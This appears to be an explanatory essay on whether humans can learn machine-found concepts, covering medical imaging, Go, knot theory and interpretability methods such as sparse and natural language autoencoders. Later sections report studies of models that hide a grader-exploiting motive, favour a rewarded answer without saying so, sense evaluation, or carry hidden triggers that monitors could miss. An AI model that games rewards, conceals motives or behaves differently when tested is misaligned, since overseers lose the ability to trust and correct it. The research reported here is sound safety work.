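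The network scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of photographs. Like the scores of the Alzheimer's formulas, these give the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so they can be compared directly with people's results. Delavari and colleagues take the similar scores as consistent with people having learned everything the network had learned. But people and the network could also get similar scores by judging different photographs correctly. To check, researchers would have to see whether people and the network make mistakes on the same photographs.

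It isn't certain that people used only the five signs. In the 400 photographs, the signs differed very little between the sexes. Men's eyes had an average of 349 branching points and women's 333, but the numbers vary so much between people that a randomly chosen man's eye has more than a randomly chosen woman's only about 58 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation, someone who used all five signs perfectly would get about 65 per cent of pairs right if the signs were independent, and less if they overlap, as branches and branching points surely do. People did slightly better than that after a quarter of an hour. The test photographs may have shown larger differences, or the practice pairs may have taught people something that nobody has named. Testing a third group that practised without hearing about the signs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

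The doctors' experience gave them no advantage, whereas Schut and colleagues had chosen world champions because they thought only experts could follow AlphaZero. Delavari and colleagues compare their result with a classic study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill thought to take years to learn. In that study, once researchers had identified and explained the feature that mattered, beginners did about as well as professionals. Some machine concepts may likewise be hard to identify but easy to learn.

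But people have learned only part of what the best networks can do. A network trained on about 1.8 million photographs scored 0.97 on the same scale, far above both the people and the small network they learned from. Ipek Oruç, who led the study, told the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, for *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), that the remaining gap means there are more differences to discover. Yamashita and colleagues started from about 40 measurements doctors already knew how to make, and reached 77.9 per cent by combining those that differed. According to Delavari and colleagues, Yamashita's group did not correct for the number of measurements it tried, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the networks use the same differences. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*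 still calls the features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

The retinal signs are easy to name, since each has a plain description, and moderately useful for predicting new cases. Delavari and colleagues did not report an intervention test, which would involve drawing extra vessels on a woman's photograph and checking whether the network's answer changes as a trained person expects.

Doctors can also start by naming the groups a machine finds. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, a network sorted retinal scans into groups without any medical labels. Two teams of specialists looked at ten scans from each group and suggested up to three features that most of the scans shared. The teams had to use clinical terms, and one possible answer was "poor image quality". That option makes it easy to spot groups that reflect problems with the image, but specialists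 who see something new have to describe it in terms meant for something else.

### Race in medical scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) describe a case that has been much harder to explain. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans in which radiologists see no sign of it. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

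The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index alone scored only 0.55, and breast density and the patients' diseases each scored 0.61. The researchers also filtered the scans, removing fine detail in one test and broad areas of light and dark in another. The networks still did well on images so degraded that the researchers could not tell they were X-rays. The signal wasn't confined to one part of the body.

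In the retinal study, pictures of what the network responded to gave the researchers guesses they could test by measurement. Here the signal seems to be everywhere, so a teacher has no specific feature to point out. There may be no single concept to learn, because race is a social category and a network could predict it accurately by adding up hundreds of weak clues about anatomy, health, and the hospitals and machines that people of different races are more likely to encounter.

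Later work supports part of this account. William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that networks' predictions of race shifted with technical factors in how staff take and process an image. These are the sort of artefacts Buckner warned about, and they are easy to understand. But they account for only part of the networks' success, and neither study produced a set of signs that a radiologist could learn to use. On the evidence of these studies, people can't predict race from x-rays themselves, even though they can name what the network is predicting.

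Of the distinctions in medicine, this one comes closest to resisting translation, but it is a poor candidate for an untranslatable one because nobody has reported a long attempt to teach it. Degraded images that look blank to the eye might also look quite different if a computer exaggerated their contrast.

### Go players and mathematicians

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs since 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their moves improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories, and they also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position.

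This is good evidence that people can use what a machine has found, but weaker evidence that they share its concepts. Players can memorise the openings a program plays most often, and so play a new and excellent move without knowing why it works. The study also has no vector or feature to compare with what the players learned. The AlphaZero experiment is smaller, but its puzzles are based on something researchers found inside the network.

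Mathematics provides a clearer case of a new concept. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how mathematicians used a network to study knots. A knot has a *signature*, a whole number calculated from a drawing of it. Many knots also have geometric properties, such as the volume of the space around them. Mathematicians had not known of a close connection between the two. The network learned to predict the signature from the geometry, and the researchers then found that three geometric quantities affected its predictions most.

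The mathematicians combined those three into a new quantity, which they called the *natural slope*:

slope = Re(λ / μ)

Here λ and μ are complex numbers that describe the geometry near the knot, and Re means the real part. For example, if λ is 6 + 2i and μ is 2i, then λ/μ is 1 − 3i and the slope is 1. They conjectured that the slope is roughly twice the signature, found counterexamples to their first version, and proved a corrected one.

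The natural slope has a name and an exact definition, and mathematicians can calculate it for any new knot of the right kind and use it in proofs. It easily passes three of the four tests. The remaining test, predicting the effect of an intervention, is harder to judge because the mathematicians did not show that the network calculates the slope internally. The network may combine the same three quantities in some messier way, so the concept they learned with its help may not be one the network uses.

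AI-written proofs are different because the argument is already written down. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step follows, but a person who runs it learns that the theorem is true and may not learn why. Mathematicians met this problem long before AI could write proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. People could understand each case, but many complained that the proof taught them nothing.

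Whether mathematicians have gained a concept from an AI's argument therefore depends on what they can do with it afterwards. Terence Tao gives an example in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025). A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a space with finitely many points, such that every point in the space has a line through it that lies in the collection, except perhaps at that point itself. Mathematicians want to know how small such a collection can be, and in three or more dimensions Tao found smaller ones than the usual random method gives. He wrote that the final proofs were entirely human work, but that output from two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaEvolve and Deep Think, inspired the first ideas for the construction.

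Tao had to understand the idea well enough to turn it into a proof for every dimension above two, which is a demanding way to use a concept oneself. The idea was also about lines and points, so an expert in the subject could recognise it immediately.

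## How much of a model's internal activity can be put into words

Terence Tao worked from text that AI systems had written. Researchers who study a language model's activations have only lists of numbers, so they need a tool to make them readable. Every tool so far leaves something out, and a sceptic could suspect that the alien concepts are in the missing part.

### What sparse autoencoders leave over

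A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that autoencoders with up to 34 million features recovered at least 65 per cent of the variance in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The part an autoencoder misses also affects what a model does. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), when Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

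Even the features that researchers find often lack a reliable label. Researchers usually test a label by checking whether it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can pass this test by describing something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature tracks. Such a label may then fail on different kinds of text.

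The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting point. Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that autoencoders trained on the same Llama 3 activations from different starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. A puzzling feature that appears in one run but not the next may therefore reflect the autoencoder rather than the network.

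The part of an activation that a dictionary misses can represent something ordinary. In the earlier toy example, a sparse autoencoder rewrote (3, 1, 4) as 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1, 0). With only one feature, its best approximation is (3, 0, 4), which leaves (0, 1, 0) unexplained. That remainder might mean that the text is in French. Single directions also describe some familiar structures poorly. The network that added numbers by rotating around circles needed two directions for each circle, and neither is easy to interpret without the other.

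### From an activation to a text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) replaced the dictionary with ordinary English. The method uses two modified copies of the model being studied. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in its prompt, in place of a word, and writes a few short passages describing it. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only this description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

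Unmodified copies are no good at this. The verbalizer has never met an activation in the place of a word, and it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore train the pair in two stages:

1. In the *warm start*, Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text that break off partway and writes down what a language model would need to keep in mind to continue them. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the points where the texts break off, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
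2. In *reinforcement learning*, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and earns more reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation. The reconstructor keeps learning at the same time.

The score is the variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average activation, and E an average over many activations. If guessing the average every time gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

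The reward doesn't require the text to be readable. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor succeed or fail together, they could develop a code, like the networks that developed codes for red triangles. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from their values after the warm start.

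They also checked the finished descriptions for a hidden code. Reordering the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

But the descriptions often make false claims. When Claude Opus 4.6 processed the start of a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. Another named a Korean chronicle that was never mentioned in a text about Korean historical records. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading the descriptions for their themes and checking them by other methods.

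### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervention. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description suggested that the rhyme would be "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. Then they changed the model's activation h at the line break to

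h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, however, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

In a more demanding version, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, but Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. The researchers may have been working at the wrong layer of Opus 4.6.

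In a second experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a note elsewhere in the prompt saying that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

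### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to find the activation. They imagine a description saying that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the score would be the same even if the second half were false or missing. Pierucci and colleagues distinguished locating a representation from interpreting it, and on Šekrst and Geld's view a fluent English sentence may only locate it.

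The rabbit experiment answers part of this objection. If "rabbit" had only helped to identify the activation, because rabbits are associated with carrots, we would have had no reason to expect the edit to change the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits had real effects, but they rightly say that the evidence for this is the intervention, not the reconstruction score. A description that nobody has tested by intervention lacks this support, even if its score is high.

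The rabbit experiment is also weak because pushing an activation towards "mouse" might make a model write about mice in any context. The reward experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't mention odd or even numbers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change may have acted like an extra instruction in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the original activation was a belief about rewards. This objection is very important for working out what the model believes, but less so for whether people can understand the representation. Predicting the effect of an intervention is one of the four tests of understanding, and somebody who had read the description could predict which way the edit would push the model's answers.

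The objection is strongest where researchers have no independent way to check. Anthropic reports that, on 26 per cent of problems in a popular programming test, descriptions showed signs that Claude knew it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The signs tended to become rarer when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic. But, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond in the same way as a representation of "I am being tested". Anyone who mistook the first for the second would misjudge the model whenever a real request looked artificial.

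Researchers can test whether a method finds a model's hidden motive if the motive was planted deliberately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in the program that graded its answers, and to conceal this. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes. An AI agent investigated the model without seeing its training data. It found the underlying motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3 per cent of the time without one. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. The motive is easy to express in English, so the limits of human concepts don't explain why that feature was missing.

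### Later tests

The verbalizer first learns to imitate Claude's guesses, so its descriptions may reflect those guesses more than the activation. Researchers tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by asking Claude to include a love of Carthage in its summaries. Reinforcement learning removed nearly every mention of Carthage, presumably because the mentions took up space without improving the reconstruction.

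They then asked Claude for false summaries. An autoencoder that started from these reached a score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started normally, yet only 0.7 per cent of the claims in its descriptions were true, against 7.6 per cent for the normal one. One likely reason the scores were so close is that Claude's false summaries still nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, which alone helps a lot with reconstruction. Even the normal autoencoder was far less accurate here than Anthropic's, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. But the experiment confirms Šekrst and Geld's main point that a text can be good for rebuilding an activation and almost useless to a reader.

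Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can become less useful even as their reconstruction score rises. In their study of Qwen3-8B, another small model, the descriptions became better at naming the mathematical technique behind an answer during the first 100 training steps, then became worse while the reconstructions kept improving. The same happened with naming the historical period of a book. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training gradually replaces such information with details that improve the reconstruction more.

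They also rewarded the verbalizer for true claims about the text and penalised it for false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. Doing it only for a short period at the end worked much better. The claims became more accurate, and scores on most other tests fell only a little.

Their most encouraging result concerns information that a model represents but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. For nearly every way of phrasing the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The descriptions had put into words information that the model had picked up from the text but couldn't state when asked. The researchers needed to know the right answers, so all three tests used familiar human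 categories.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions change systematically when activations do. They used analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", where they would take the activation for "king", subtract the one for "man", add the one for "woman", and give the result to the verbalizer. Across four models, the descriptions named the right fourth word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The activation for the third word alone sometimes suggested the answer, but with those cases excluded the figure was still 77 to 82 per cent. If the verbalizer were only producing likely themes, we would not expect its descriptions to omit the subtracted word, which is closely related to the others.

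### What a score of 0.7 leaves open

A score of 0.7 does not mean that people understand 70 per cent of what a model is doing, or that the other 30 per cent is alien.

The score depends on how well the reconstructor, a language model, can use the descriptions. In the experiment with false summaries, it could rebuild activations from descriptions that would have misled any person. A person might also understand a description and still learn nothing about what the activation does.

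The missing 30 per cent may also represent familiar concepts. A description of a few hundred words can't give thousands of numbers exactly, just as a stranger couldn't accurately draw a friend's face from a description, even though the face is an ordinary one. The verbalizer may also be badly trained, or may leave out familiar things because they help little with the reconstruction.

Part of an activation can also matter a lot while contributing little to the variance. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. One tracks the topic of the text and has a variance of 99, while the other tracks whether the model is about to lie and has a variance of 1. A description that gives the topic exactly but leaves out lying scores 0.99, while one that covers only lying scores 0.01.

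### The part of an activation that a model can talk about

Real models are a little like this example. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described a small part of the activity in Claude models that has an outsized effect on what the models can report and reason about. Anthropic researchers found it with a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*.

The tool measures what a representation disposes a model to say. If we change an activation h slightly, the change passes through the later layers and alters the final activations, both at that word and at later ones. The researchers record how much each entry of the final activations changes for a small change in each entry of h, and average the results over a thousand texts:

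J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Each layer has its own table of numbers, J. Multiplying h by J estimates h's typical effect on the final activations, and the model's output step then converts this estimate into a score for every word (strictly, token) in its vocabulary.

Each word therefore has a direction, and the activation's dot product with that direction measures how strongly it promotes the word. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (2, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0, 1). An activation of (3, 1) then scores 6 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". A representation is *verbalizable* in this sense if, on average across many texts, it makes the model more likely to output a particular word now or later, even if the model never outputs that word in the current text.

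There are more words than entries in an activation, so one could rebuild almost any activation by combining enough word directions. The researchers therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, which is about how many are active above chance. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the *J-space*. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

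To find out what the J-space does, the researchers split each activation that represents a particular concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically had 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, which had about 93 per cent of the variance.

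The J-space also matters for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" partway through the network, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6".

### What the rest of the activation does

Much of the activity outside the J-space seems to serve tasks the model does automatically. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, evidently using another representation of the language.

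In a second example, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length, and broke its own lines at roughly that length. No number appeared in the J-space while it did so. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed that answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

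The researchers also suppressed the strongest word directions across many layers at once. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. But its accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider.

So most of the variance lies in a part of the activation that the model can't readily put into words. People can still understand some of it. For example, the researchers could work out that the model was keeping track of the length of a line, which is a familiar concept. When they compared features from sparse autoencoders with the J-space, most lay outside it, and these were mainly about syntax and bookkeeping.

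That last finding covers only what the sparse autoencoders had isolated and somebody could label. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept without a word might appear as several loosely related words. At some points the researchers could make no sense of the top-ranked words. They don't know whether these words reflect noise, concepts that need several words, or something real that they failed to recognise, and they haven't counted how often this happens. Those readouts would be a good place to look for machine-specific concepts.

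A model's inability to describe something may still be dangerous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. A monitor that relied only on the model's descriptions could miss it.

The researchers suggest that language models reason in a format close to words because they can only produce words. If so, their internal activity may be unusually easy to translate into words. People also act with their bodies, and some of their thoughts are pictures or planned movements that are hard to describe. The researchers predict that a model able to generate images could develop a visual part of its workspace. The internal activity of a robot's controller might be even harder to put into words, though engineers could study the robot's movements.

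### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues' experiments with invented words, such as the one for which Gemma suggested the synonym "lack", are another way to get a model to describe something inside it. They measured how much of the intended change a word or an explanation produced as

(x − base) / (target − base)

where x is the result, "base" is the model's normal behaviour and "target" is the behaviour in the training examples. Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, the training examples 1.2 and the "lack" answers 15.8, so "lack" produced 27.1/41.7, or 65 per cent, of the intended change.

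Hewitt and colleagues found that, across seven simple concepts such as flattery and brevity, the new words produced 92 per cent of the intended change on average. The model's longer explanations produced 83 per cent, and the best single synonym produced 39 per cent. A model can therefore describe much of a new word's effect on it in a paragraph, but usually not in one existing word.

In this test, though, a model reads the explanation, as with natural language autoencoders. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the explanation would help a person or, like "lack", only works on models. Researchers could check by showing people the explanation without the training examples and asking them to identify which answers the new word had produced.

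These seven concepts are also all human ones. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine's concept when they trained a new word to mean answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. People have no word for this quality and might struggle to recognise it. The new word helped steer Gemma towards such answers, whereas showing it a few examples in the prompt generally didn't work. But asking for such answers is much easier than knowing what they have in common.

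### Translating activations and explaining mechanisms

Translating activations into text is a different goal from explaining how a model works. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a natural language autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one point. It doesn't show how the model combines representations across layers or what procedure it follows. Researchers might learn from a description that a network was adding two numbers, but not that it did so by rotating around circles.

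Anthropic used the method in safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. It tries to confirm the method's findings by other means before fully trusting them. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so running it on every word of a long transcript or using it to monitor a model throughout training is impractical. Researchers read only a sample of a long transcript's activations, and they could miss a concept that the model uses elsewhere in the transcript.
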